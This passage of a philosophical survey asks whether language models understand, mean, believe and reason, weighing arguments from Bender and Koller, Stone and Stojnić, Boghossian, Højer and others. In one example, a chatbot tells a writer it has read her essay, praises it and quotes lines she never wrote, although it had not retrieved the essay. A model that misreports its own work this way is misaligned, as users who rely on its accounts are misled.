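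Someone who says that a model only predicts tokens may mean only to describe its training. If so, she and an inflationist who accepts that description disagree only about what to call the result. If she means that the model copies answers from its training text, she has made a claim that could be false. Disputes about belief are harder to settle. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that a model might have "F-beliefs", named after the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which are internal states that have a content and play the causal role that people associate with beliefs. This is Chalmers's subscript gambit with a letter instead of a number. A deflationist could admit that a model has F-beliefs and still say that it doesn't really believe anything. She would then have to name something that human beliefs have and F-beliefs lack. If she couldn't, she and the inflationist would disagree only about the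 word "belief".

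## What it takes to understand, and whether language models do

Some people would deny that a language model understands language even if it never made a mistake. To distinguish these people from everyone else, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) ask in *Do Zombies Understand?* whether an imaginary chatbot called Z understands. Z runs on ordinary computer hardware and only does mathematics on its input. Anyone may inspect its code, weights and training data. It beats people on every present and future language test, and it seemingly has no experience. Z is modelled on the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and reacts to injury as we do, but feels no pain.

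They give a definition for each answer. A model *functionally* understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. It *consciously* understands the task if it functionally understands it and is also conscious. On their account, people who say that Z understands mean functional understanding, and people who deny it mean conscious understanding. They call the disagreement terminological and don't think either definition is the correct one.

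The subscript gambit shows how far this is right. Suppose Anna says that Z understands and Ben says that it doesn't. They agree to use "understanding1" for functional understanding and "understanding2" for conscious understanding. Both accept that Z understands1 everything, because the story stipulates it. If they also accept that Z has no experience, they agree that it understands2 nothing. In that case they no longer disagree about Z, so their argument was about the word "understand".

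They may still disagree about a real chatbot. It fails some tests, so they can argue about which tasks it understands1. They can also argue about whether it is conscious, and even about whether a machine like Z is possible. Some people think that consciousness helps produce understanding, so that nothing without it could pass every test. Goldstein and Stanovsky rightly treat this as compatible with Ben's view, but it is a claim about what causes good performance rather than a definition. Each new success by an apparently unconscious machine counts against it, and its defenders would have to find a test that such machines keep failing or conclude that the machines are conscious.

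The functional definition also applies to one task at a time, so it oddly implies that a chess program that beats everyone understands chess, and presumably that a pocket calculator understands long division. AI researchers haven't generally talked this way. In one of their tests, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the paper introducing a popular version called this ability "fundamental to understanding natural language". When models reached very high scores, researchers mostly moved on to other tests. Goldstein and Stanovsky describe this as moving the goalposts, but the researchers may only have concluded that a high score was poor evidence of understanding, much as Deep Blue showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence.

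### How Z gets its answers

Someone might therefore object that whether Z understands depends on how it works, not on whether it is conscious. On this view, Z understands if it works things out, but not if it exploits accidental regularities in its training text or looks its answers up in an enormous table, like Block's machine.

Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z couldn't be using either trick. An accidental regularity breaks down somewhere, or it wouldn't be accidental, so some test would expose it. And people can produce infinitely many meaningful texts, while Z has finite hardware, so no table it stored could cover them all.

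The reply works even though its point about infinity is weaker than it looks. Nobody will ever type infinitely many sentences to Z, but even Block's table for an hour's conversation was impossibly large. The reply doesn't help much with real chatbots, because a model that passes 95 per cent of its tests could well be relying on shortcuts. The objector is then right to ask how it works.

The reply also doesn't answer people who think understanding requires something other than the absence of tricks. Many philosophers think that understanding a word requires a connection to what it stands for, or that meaning something requires an intention. Z might pass every test without either. Goldstein and Stanovsky believe that the question of consciousness underlies all discussion of whether language models understand, and they quote Emily Bender and her colleagues as an example. But the quoted passage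 is about people who share common ground, have intentions and keep track of each other's minds, and someone could require all of that without requiring consciousness.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns. After listening for a while, it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages the small talk. Then the islander reports that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to have nothing useful to say, because it has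 never come across a bear or a stick.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had named the general difficulty "the symbol grounding problem" in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters would lead her only to other strings, never to anything the characters stand for. Harnad thought some symbols must get their meaning through the senses.

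The octopus story predicts that a system trained only on form couldn't give useful advice about a bear attack. That prediction looks wrong if applied to chatbots, which can offer sensible advice about bears because people have written so much about them, though a defender can say that the octopus had only two islanders to learn from. That leaves the claim that the advice, however good, isn't connected with bears. This follows partly from how Bender and Koller define their terms. They define form as marks and sounds, and meaning as the relation between form and what speakers intend to convey, so a system that receives only form doesn't receive meaning. But their definitions don't settle whether such a system could *work out* enough about meaning from form. The argument also doesn't apply directly to the many current models that learn from pictures as well as text.

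One group of critics replies that relations among words can supply at least some meaning. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (not Ariel Goldstein, the inventor of Z) and Levinstein describe an experiment that supports this view. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples of how to name the 1's position. After seeing examples only for north and east, the model could also name positions to the south and west. After examples that matched reds with the numerical codes computers use for colours, it could match blues with their codes too. Patel and Pavlick also rotated the grids so that remembering the usual answers wouldn't help. The model's words for directions seem to have already stood in roughly the right relations to one another, and a few examples were enough to attach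 them to the grid.

That is good evidence that text teaches a model something about how colours or directions are related. Bender and Koller could still object that grids and colour codes are also text, so the model has only connected symbols with other symbols.

Words like "and" don't stand for anything, so their relations to other expressions might be enough to give them meaning. On a view that Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply to language models, "and" means what it does because of the inferences people make with it. From "it is raining" and "it is cold", they infer "it is raining and it is cold", and from the longer sentence they infer each part. If a model follows the same pattern, it should mean the same by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) answer in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an electrical circuit can follow this pattern. A lamp may light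 only when two switches are both on, but nobody says the wiring means "and". The pattern is a logical one only if its parts are already claims that can be true or false.

Other critics of Bender and Koller rely on the history of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, since the proof was Gödel's, but it is still *about Peano*, although she has never met him and her only belief about him is wrong. She can refer to him because she got his name from people who used it for him. Language models also get their words from people who used them meaningfully, as Mandelkern and Linzen point out, and so did Bender and Koller's octopus.

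Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as other people do. In an example they cite from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight, little more than belonging to a community of speakers, and they see no clear argument that a model lacks it.

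### Do the sentences mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack the intentions needed for meaning. On their view, a string of words has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had suitable intentions, so everything a language model writes is meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases like this one. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners would naturally take her to mean the sports kind, which would make her sentence true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. They think the point holds for all words, since any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages and something has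 to connect a speaker with one of them. In Sita's case, it is enough that her concept of the animal, rather than of the sports equipment, led her to use the word, even if she didn't deliberate.

To support the second premise, they look at how models process text. A model assigns "bat" the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the writer meant. They see no way for a program to register what kind of data its numbers encode, since the same sort of program can learn from text, proteins or brain scans. They say that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

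Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why the output seems meaningful with an example adapted from Putnam. An ant crawling through sand happens to leave a trail that looks like Sita's sentence. A passer-by will read it as a sentence but admit, when pressed, that it doesn't mean anything. They call what she reads into the trail "ersatz meaning". Readers do the same with chatbot output, and this is often useful. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer mentioning bats, will sensibly think of the animal and may learn something true.

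*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) sets out the problem as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots produce meaningful language, meaningful language requires communicative intentions, and chatbots don't have communicative intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second.

They think critics of chatbots need the first claim. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it would read them as an editor would, called one "a stunning piece" and quoted lines she had never written. It hadn't retrieved that essay. People who complain that its statements were false assume the statements meant something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say the statements were false only as English speakers would naturally read them, but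 this is a roundabout way to accuse a chatbot of getting something wrong.

Stone and Stojnić argue against the second claim by pointing to human mistakes. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. She didn't intend to use that word, yet what she said is false rather than meaningless, and she loses the point. Similarly, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse tests a patient, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. On Stone and Stojnić's view, which word a speaker has produced depends on which item the process of speaking selected from her mental store of words, and on that item's history. A language model can meet a similar condition without intending anything.

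Hattiangadi and Schoubye might reply that the contestant and the doctor were at least trying to use English, while the ant wasn't trying to do anything. Stone and Stojnić instead compare the chatbot with a chess program. The program doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess, but its outputs count as moves because its designers made it act in accordance with them. This seems a better comparison than the ant, because a chatbot's output, unlike the shape of the ant's trail, depends throughout on how people use words.

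The two sides also disagree about whether models represent the two senses of "bat" differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that "bat" starts out as the same list of numbers every time, but the model then revises the list to fit the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić explain that training pushes the numbers for "racket" one way when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and another way near "din" and "banging". They cite strong evidence that models distinguish word senses in this way. So a model can have different internal states for the two kinds of bat. This removes one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for the second premise, but they can still say that nothing connects either state with actual bats, which brings back the problem of grounding.

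Stone and Stojnić say that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning when Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, produces it. They set aside the question of whether Claude itself means anything by the sentence, which they consider more difficult. Someone can therefore accept their view and still deny that chatbots understand what they write.

### From answering questions to having a mind

The remaining solution to the puzzle is to say that chatbots do have communicative intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) say this in defending what they call the Whole Hog thesis, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", which knows, believes and desires things. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of mind or the mathematics inside the model. Someone who answers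 a question normally knows the answer, and someone who knows something believes it. Someone who makes a suggestion normally wants to achieve something by it. Mental states are connected in this way, so anyone who grants a chatbot one of them will find it hard to deny it the rest.

The problem is the first step. A display at a railway station answers when the next train leaves, in the sense that it shows the right words at the right time, but it doesn't know anything about trains. If ChatGPT "answers" only in this sense, it doesn't follow that it knows anything. If answering does imply knowing, a sceptic won't grant that ChatGPT answers. She can also argue in the opposite direction that, since ChatGPT wants nothing, it can't really be making suggestions. Cappelen and Dever think that people's ordinary descriptions of chatbots are reliable enough to put the burden of proof on the sceptic. Stone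 and Stojnić complain that this doesn't explain what an intention could be if ChatGPT has one.

Goldstein and Levinstein use almost the reverse method. They take existing theories of belief and desire and check whether language models meet their conditions. Nearly all the theories require internal states that represent the world, and dispositions to act. They differ on what makes a state a representation. The state may have to carry information about the world, affect what the system does, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Some theories also require its structure to match the structure of what it represents, as a map's does, and others require it to have arisen through selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all of these conditions, based mainly on what researchers have found inside the models.

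They are much less sure about action. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to best explain them. If a chatbot urges a user to save money and then, after a trivial change of wording, urges her to spend it, it is hard to say which it wants her to do. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they may make and follow plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't find this decisive.

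If they are right, a model could represent a great deal about the world without wanting anything. That would break the network that Cappelen and Dever rely on, and it would mean that "Does it understand?" and "Does it have a mind like ours?" may have different answers, even for people who agree on what both questions mean.

### Which disagreements are about the models

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions. He distinguishes *inferential* semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to each other, from *referential* semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. Knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle is inferential, while knowing which things are cars is referential.

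1. Language models have only syntax, meaning patterns in which forms follow which. (Searle, Bender and Koller)
2. They have inferential semantics but not referential semantics. (Piantadosi and Hill)
3. They have both, because the structure of what they have learned matches the structure of the world. (Søgaard's own earlier work)
4. They have both, because their words reach them through chains of human use. (Mandelkern and Linzen)
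5. Only chatbots have referential semantics, because they have learned from people's feedback. (Patrick Butlin)

Søgaard prefers a sixth position, which combines the third and fourth. For example, a model's grasp of colour words might depend on internal structure, and its grasp of proper names on chains of use.

He suspects that people who hold the first two positions largely agree. Models are good at recognising synonyms and at judging what follows from what, and one side calls this ability syntax while the other calls it semantics. The first position would be clearly different if it implied that models had memorised all their inferences, but then it would be false, since models can't memorise that much. As a test, he proposes that a model has inferential semantics if it has built a world model, a broad web of relations among everyday concepts. Even this test might not settle the matter,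 since a model that has learned to separate verbs from nouns can look very much like one that has learned to separate processes from things.

Facts about models matter more in the dispute between the second and third positions. Søgaard argues that if a model learned only how words relate to other words in the same language, nobody should be able to line up the word maps of two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without any examples of translation. Researchers have done this, and have also matched models' word maps with those of systems that process images. Anyone who expected such attempts to fail was wrong about the models. But Søgaard claims support only for "weak" reference, a connection with some other representation of the world, such as an image system's. Someone who requires a connection with the world itself can accept every experiment and keep her position, because her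 remaining disagreement with Søgaard is about what reference requires.

The appeal to chains of use has a problem too. Suppose two models learn from the sentence "Benny slams the door", and both can then fill in "door", but one relies on the word "slams" and the other on the name "Benny". The first seems to understand the sentence better, but the fourth position gives no reason to say so, because both models stand in the same chain of use. Which word a model relies on is a factual question, and researchers could test it with a sentence in which somebody other than Benny slams something.

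No such check could decide between the fourth and fifth positions. Suppose developers train a model on human feedback, but it already performs so well that none of its weights change. According to the fifth position, the resulting chatbot can refer to things and the original model can't, although the two are identical. If people then copied both files across the internet, some copies would understand language and others wouldn't. Søgaard finds this absurd. Butlin could reply that a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery differ in the same way, because a banknote's origin matters as well as its physical features.

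### Are the theories arguing about a word?

Millière and Buckner observe that researchers bring assumptions about meaning and reference to these debates, often without stating them, and that these assumptions determine which evidence counts. Søgaard is impressed that a dictionary can be extracted from two word maps. Someone who thinks that meaning comes from speakers' intentions could understand the experiment and still not be impressed. Whether their disagreement about the model is verbal depends on whether their underlying disagreement about meaning is verbal.

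Some of the disagreement is probably verbal, because "meaning" can refer either to what a sentence means by the conventions of a language or to what its producer intends to convey. Stone and Stojnić say that a chatbot's sentences have meaning in the first sense, and they leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything by them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the sentences lack meaning in the second sense, but that readers who apply the conventions of English to them often learn something true. These positions are much closer than the papers' titles suggest.

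But they still disagree about human speech. Stone and Stojnić take an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers tend to think the speaker has called Reagan "her" by mistake. If speakers' intentions settled what pronouns refer to, readers should easily take "her" to be Thatcher, who is the only woman mentioned and makes better sense of the sentence. According to Stone and Stojnić, the impression of a mistake persists even if the speaker immediately explains that she meant Thatcher. They conclude that a rule of English, which matches the pronoun with the name in the same position in the first half, overrides the speaker's intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be able to explain the example differently, but then both sides are arguing about how English works, and they can test their explanations on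 more sentences and readers. If Stone and Stojnić are right about people, a chatbot's lack of intentions is no reason to call its sentences meaningless.

The dispute about the identical copies is much harder to defend as substantive. Butlin and Søgaard could agree about every weight in both files, where each file came from and everything either will ever output. If they then stopped using the words "refer" and "understand", it is hard to see what they would still disagree about. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that there is no definite fact about how existing concepts apply to them, and that it would be better to ask which concepts to adopt. That seems right about the copies, unless being *about* something is a bedrock concept. Some philosophers do hold that representation is basic, or that it depends on experience. One of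 them could insist that there is a further fact about which copy has thoughts about the world, but could not show Søgaard which copy it was.

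## What it takes to reason

Ben wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet and puts on his boots. Boghossian (2012) gives this example in *What is inference?* and asks what makes it a piece of reasoning.

Ben's first two thoughts could cause the third without his reasoning from them. Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought reliably causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first. John Broome, another philosopher, gives a similar example in *Responses* (2016), in which someone sees the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop and suddenly remembers that a building once stood there. Seeing the sunset brought the belief back, but the sunset isn't evidence for it.

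Transitions like the depressive's are associations. Reasoning, roughly, is moving from some beliefs or other attitudes to new ones in a way that is sensitive to whether the first support the second. This allows for mistakes. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) point out in *How LLMs Might Think* that a maths teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference.

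Gottlieb and colleagues use this point against Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that language models don't think. Stoljar and Zhang hold that a thinker must be mostly rational, and that a model's premises could only be about words, and such premises don't support conclusions about the world. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that drawing bad conclusions is irrational, and only a thinker can be irrational. That seems right about ordinary mistakes, but if none of a system's transitions made sense, it would be hard to say why anyone should call them inferences.

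Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a transition from premises to a conclusion to depend on whether the premises support the conclusion. Ben's inference is a useful test case for their accounts, and so is a chatbot that receives the same two premises and replies, "The streets are wet, so wear boots."

### Getting it right in new cases

The least demanding account requires only that a system usually reach conclusions its premises support, including in cases that are new to it. *Language and Thought* (2025) deliberately uses a standard about this low, and defends the claim that language models reason by that standard. They regularly make reasonably good inferences about language, causes, people, logic and mathematics, and not just by memorising.

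Ben meets this standard if he would also conclude from a night of snow that the roofs are white, and the chatbot meets it if it can draw similar conclusions from premises that weren't in its training text. A pocket calculator also handles new sums but can't do anything else, which is presumably why *Language and Thought* requires success across many subjects.

Cameron Buckner has defended an undemanding account of reasoning, meant to accommodate animals and infants. Gottlieb and colleagues describe his example of lions, which don't usually hunt giraffes, but those in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. A lioness who sees a giraffe there judges that the situation is like earlier ones and attacks. If the sand is too shallow, the giraffe kicks her, but on Buckner's view she has still made an inference, though a bad one. He doesn't think there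 is a sharp line between inference and association.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) denies that models reason, even though they often give the right answer. It argues that models often follow "smoke" with "fire" because the two words frequently occur together as cause and effect. It says their occasional successes against humans are often a sign of overfitting, which means fitting familiar examples too closely to cope with new ones. This claim predicts that models will struggle with new cases, and researchers test it by altering problems that models can already solve.

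### Following a rule

Someone might object that Ben followed a rule rather than merely arriving at the right answer. The rule, modus ponens, is to infer "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q", and it works whatever P and Q are about. In Boghossian's example, someone hears that a Malament-Hogarth space-time has no Cauchy surface, and that x is such a space-time. They can conclude that x has no Cauchy surface while knowing next to nothing about either concept.

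Millière and Buckner explain the contrast with a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Some computations depend on their particular contents, as when a model has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Others apply the same procedure to any content. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) base their account of inference on the second kind. They hold that a basic inference is a transition between sentence-like mental representations, guided by a rule built into the system. The thinker needn't be conscious of the rule, and it needn't be a good one.

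Whether a chatbot meets this condition depends on how it produces its answers, so a correct answer about wet streets isn't enough to tell. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which a small model learned a general procedure for tracking variables, though they say it is less clear what this implies for models trained on ordinary text. People don't follow rules perfectly either. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, and Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models. So a critic who requires reasoners to ignore content completely would have to exclude most people.

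Broome asks how following a rule differs from merely behaving in accordance with one. Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, compares someone who picks the number 125 at random with someone who gives 125 as the answer to 68 + 57. Only the second person's answer *seems right* to her. Broome means that she treats the answer as one that could be wrong, and would give it up if she checked it and it no longer seemed right. He doesn't mean that she has a special feeling. In his later paper he adds that an answer is right by her own rule because it would keep coming up if she repeated the sum several times.

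Ben's conclusion passes Broome's test easily, because he can go over it again and will get the same result. This part of Broome's account doesn't exclude the chatbot, since he defines seeming right by dispositions rather than experience. Researchers could give the chatbot the same premises fifty times and ask it to check each answer. If it kept answering "wet" and confirmed that answer when it checked, that would be some evidence that it follows a rule. If it changed its answer whenever anyone asked "Are you sure?", that would be evidence that it doesn't. But Broome also says that a reasoner operates on the contents of her attitudes, such as her beliefs. Someone who thinks that chatbots have no beliefs will say that this one has nothing to reason with, however stable its answers are.

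### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian adds a further requirement, which he calls the taking condition. A person infers a conclusion only if he thinks, in some sense, that his premises support it, and draws it for that reason. Boghossian's main argument is that reasoning is something a person does to find out what follows, not just something that happens in him. He thinks the condition also explains why a mathematician, but not a scientist, should be upset to learn that her premises only make her conclusion likely, since the mathematician took her premises to guarantee it.

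It is hard to say what this "taking" is. Perhaps Ben has a further belief, that if it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, showed what goes wrong if this belief is just another premise. Achilles has two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

(A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.

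(B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to some third thing.

(Z) Those two sides are equal.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept C as well, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write it down and still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles asks him to accept D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator comes back months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps and the Tortoise still hasn't drawn the conclusion.

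Adding premises can't replace the step from premises to conclusion. If a chatbot can't draw conclusions, a developer can't fix that by adding "Always draw the conclusion that follows" to its instructions, because the chatbot would have to apply that sentence too.

Boghossian knows about this regress and also worries that the condition may require concepts that some reasoners lack. Luke, for example, is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may have no concept of a premise or of one belief's justifying another. Boghossian therefore looks for a simpler kind of taking. He considers an intuition that the conclusion follows, a readiness to cite the premises when asked, and a disposition to move from premises to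 conclusion, and rejects all three. He prefers to say that the thinker follows a rule. But if following a rule means understanding what it requires and concluding that one should do it, then it already involves inference, and the account is circular. He finally suggests treating rule-following as unanalysable.

Other philosophers would give up the condition because of these difficulties. Crispin Wright (2012) thinks it should be dropped, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. Broome keeps a weak version. He thinks that Ben's being disposed to draw the conclusion, and to have it seem right to him, can itself count as taking the premises to support the conclusion.

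Boghossian also discusses only reasoning of which the thinker is, or can become, aware, and sets aside the quick, automatic thinking that happens without any sense of control. A critic who uses his condition to deny that chatbots reason therefore has to say either that automatic human inference isn't reasoning or that the condition applies only to one kind of reasoning, in which case a chatbot might do the other kind.

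The chatbot may write that people should wear boots "because it rained". On Boghossian's view, being ready to cite a reason can be good evidence that it was one's reason, but can't make it one's reason. This applies to Ben as much as to the chatbot. Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, once denied that a simple robot could reason, because it couldn't ask itself whether its beliefs were consistent and then adjust them. A chatbot can at least write out such a question, answer it and change its conclusion. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether the written question makes any difference.

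If Boghossian is right that nobody can analyse rule-following, researchers can't use his account to work out what to look for in a chatbot, or in Ben's brain. He accepts that reasoning may then be as hard to explain scientifically as consciousness.

### Being answerable for a conclusion

Robert Brandom explains reasoning as something people do together by making claims and holding each other to them. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) applies his ideas to language models. When Ben tells his neighbour that the streets are wet, he commits himself to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that the pavement outside his house is wet. She can ask whether he is entitled to say it. He can cite the rain, but if she shows him that he only dreamed it, he has to withdraw his claim or she will stop relying on what he says. Brandom calls keeping track of these commitments and entitlements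 "scorekeeping".

Fenoglio argues that a chatbot doesn't take part in this practice, even though its sentences are used in it. People decide whether its claim about the streets is correct and bear the consequences of believing it. He calls his criterion "positional" because it concerns a participant's place among others who can challenge and sanction it. He says that "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", and that this is by design. Improving the model therefore wouldn't help it meet the criterion, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

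This claim is about the chatbot's standing, not how it works. A Brandomian can say that Ben reasons even when he is alone in his bedroom, because he belongs to a community that could hold him to his conclusion. But if a hermit and a chatbot made the same inferences by the same method, the difference between them would lie entirely in their relations to other people. Those relations seem to matter much more to whether anyone can blame them for a false claim than to whether they worked anything out.

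### A test for association

Gottlieb and colleagues offer a test that doesn't depend on choosing between these accounts. Someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. Afterwards its smell makes her feel sick, and telling her that the fish had been poisoned and was otherwise harmless doesn't help. Only further experience can weaken the association, either smelling the fish repeatedly without being ill (extinction) or having pleasant experiences with it (counterconditioning). Ben, by contrast, will give up his belief about the streets if he learns that it didn't rain.

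They then consider how people can change a model's transitions. Suppose a model always puts "furiously" after "sleep". If its developers train it on more text in which "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", it will gradually stop. Gottlieb and colleagues call this extinction. If a model tells users that their questions are stupid, human raters can mark those answers down, which is like counterconditioning. Developers can also change how randomly a model picks its next word, but this doesn't act on any particular transition. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that if language models think at all, they probably only associate.

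An obvious objection is that users can change a chatbot's answer by talking to it. If they tell it that the rain was in a dream, it can withdraw its advice about boots in the next sentence, whereas nausea doesn't usually go away when someone is told it is unfounded. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that conversation doesn't look like extinction or counterconditioning, but they deny that it is rational persuasion. They argue that a thinker can respond to a reason only by believing it, that a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights, and that the weights don't change during a conversation.

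This is the weakest step in Gottlieb and colleagues' argument. A traveller who hears that her train leaves from platform 4 can act on this and forget it by evening, and it would be odd to deny that she acted for a reason. Someone could likewise say that a chatbot's calculations from the text of a conversation temporarily hold what its user has told it. Gottlieb and colleagues might reply that this isn't a belief. If both sides agreed about how the text affected those calculations, they would be arguing about the word "belief".

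### The argument from Markov kernels

Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that standard definitions of reasoning don't fit what language models compute. He summarises those definitions as thinking about something "in a logical manner", or thinking logically and systematically to make an inference. He instead describes a language model as an implicit Markov kernel.

A kernel of this kind is a rule that assigns probabilities to what comes next, given what is there now. A toy version might look only at the last two words:

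- After "the cat": "sat" 0.6, "ran" 0.3, "slept" 0.1.
- After "cat sat": "down" 0.7, "still" 0.3.

It is a *Markov* kernel because only the current context matters, not how it came about. If the program always picks the most likely word, it will continue "the cat sat" the same way whether a user typed "sat" or the program added it, as Højer points out with a similar example. A language model does this with a much longer context. With 50,000 possible tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, a complete list would need 50,000^1000, or about 10^4699, rows, which is too many to write down. The kernel is *implicit* because a program computes each row from the model's weights as needed.

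Højer thinks that apparent reasoning is a kind of stability in this kernel. Suppose the context contains Ben's two premises and ends with "so the streets are". If the model gives "wet" a probability of 0.97, it falls short of certainty by 0.03. Højer calls this shortfall δ, so that for a rule leading from x to y:

probability of y after x ≥ 1 − δ

Someone could also swap the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference. If "wet" then falls to 0.90 and "dry" rises from 0.03 to 0.10, the two sets of probabilities differ by 0.07, whereas a perfectly logical system's would not differ at all. Højer uses ε for the largest difference such changes make. Training doesn't force either number to be zero. It rewards the model for matching the training text, so any logic in the model's output comes from regularities in that text. He concludes that models are pattern matchers rather than genuine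 reasoners, and that researchers should replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of prediction.

The description is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A program that proves theorems by strict logic, within a limited memory, is also a Markov kernel. It gives the next correct line a probability of 1 and every other line a probability of 0. So a Markov kernel can follow logical rules. A physicist could also describe Ben's brain by listing the probabilities of its next state given its present state and surroundings. The list wouldn't include reasons, but nobody would conclude that Ben had none. Højer's argument is close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

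Højer's better argument is that nothing in a model's training guarantees that ε and δ are small, and he cites studies in which models failed simple problems. But nothing guarantees this in people either. Højer mentions Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's principle that irrelevant changes shouldn't affect a rational person's choices, but these psychologists are famous for showing that people violate it. Hardly anyone reasons if reasoning requires perfect stability, and if it requires only a good deal of stability, someone has to measure how much models have. Højer proposes ways of measuring it, but adds that the results would only illustrate how stable the kernel is. In that case, no result could count against his denial that models reason, which makes the denial a matter of definition.

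The definition isn't standard either. One survey he quotes includes "informal reasoning", which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. His preferred word, "inference", won't end the confusion among philosophers, because Boghossian uses it for what Ben does with his beliefs.

### Four subscripts

Millière and Buckner think the case for reasoning in language models is weak on demanding accounts, which require beliefs and an appreciation of reasons. On accounts that require only the right transitions between structured representations, they find increasingly suggestive evidence that models can meet the standard in principle, if not yet in practice. They warn that a seemingly substantive disagreement may hide an ambiguity about what people are trying to explain.

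The subscript gambit can show when this has happened. Anna and Ben needed two senses of "reason" for their seating puzzle, but the accounts above need four, which replace those two:

- **Reasoning1** is reliably reaching conclusions that the premises support, including in new cases.
- **Reasoning2** is reaching them by following a rule that applies whatever the premises are about.
- **Reasoning3** is drawing a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it.
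- **Reasoning4** is drawing a conclusion to which one is committed and which others can ask one to defend.

*Language and Thought* says that models reason1, and *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* attributes much of their success to overfitting. They disagree about how well models will do on unfamiliar problems, so their dispute is about the models. Højer's dispute with *Language and Thought* may be mostly verbal. He can accept that models draw good conclusions in many subjects, and *Language and Thought* can accept that nothing guarantees their logic. If they also expect the same number of mistakes, they differ only over how strict the standard for "reasoning" should be.

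Gottlieb and colleagues deny that models reason2 because they think models only associate. Someone who thinks a model has learned a general rule for "if" disagrees with them about how the model works, and would still disagree if neither side used the word "reason". Researchers can look for the rule. If researchers found it and Gottlieb and colleagues still objected that the model had no beliefs to apply the rule to, they would be arguing about a different question.

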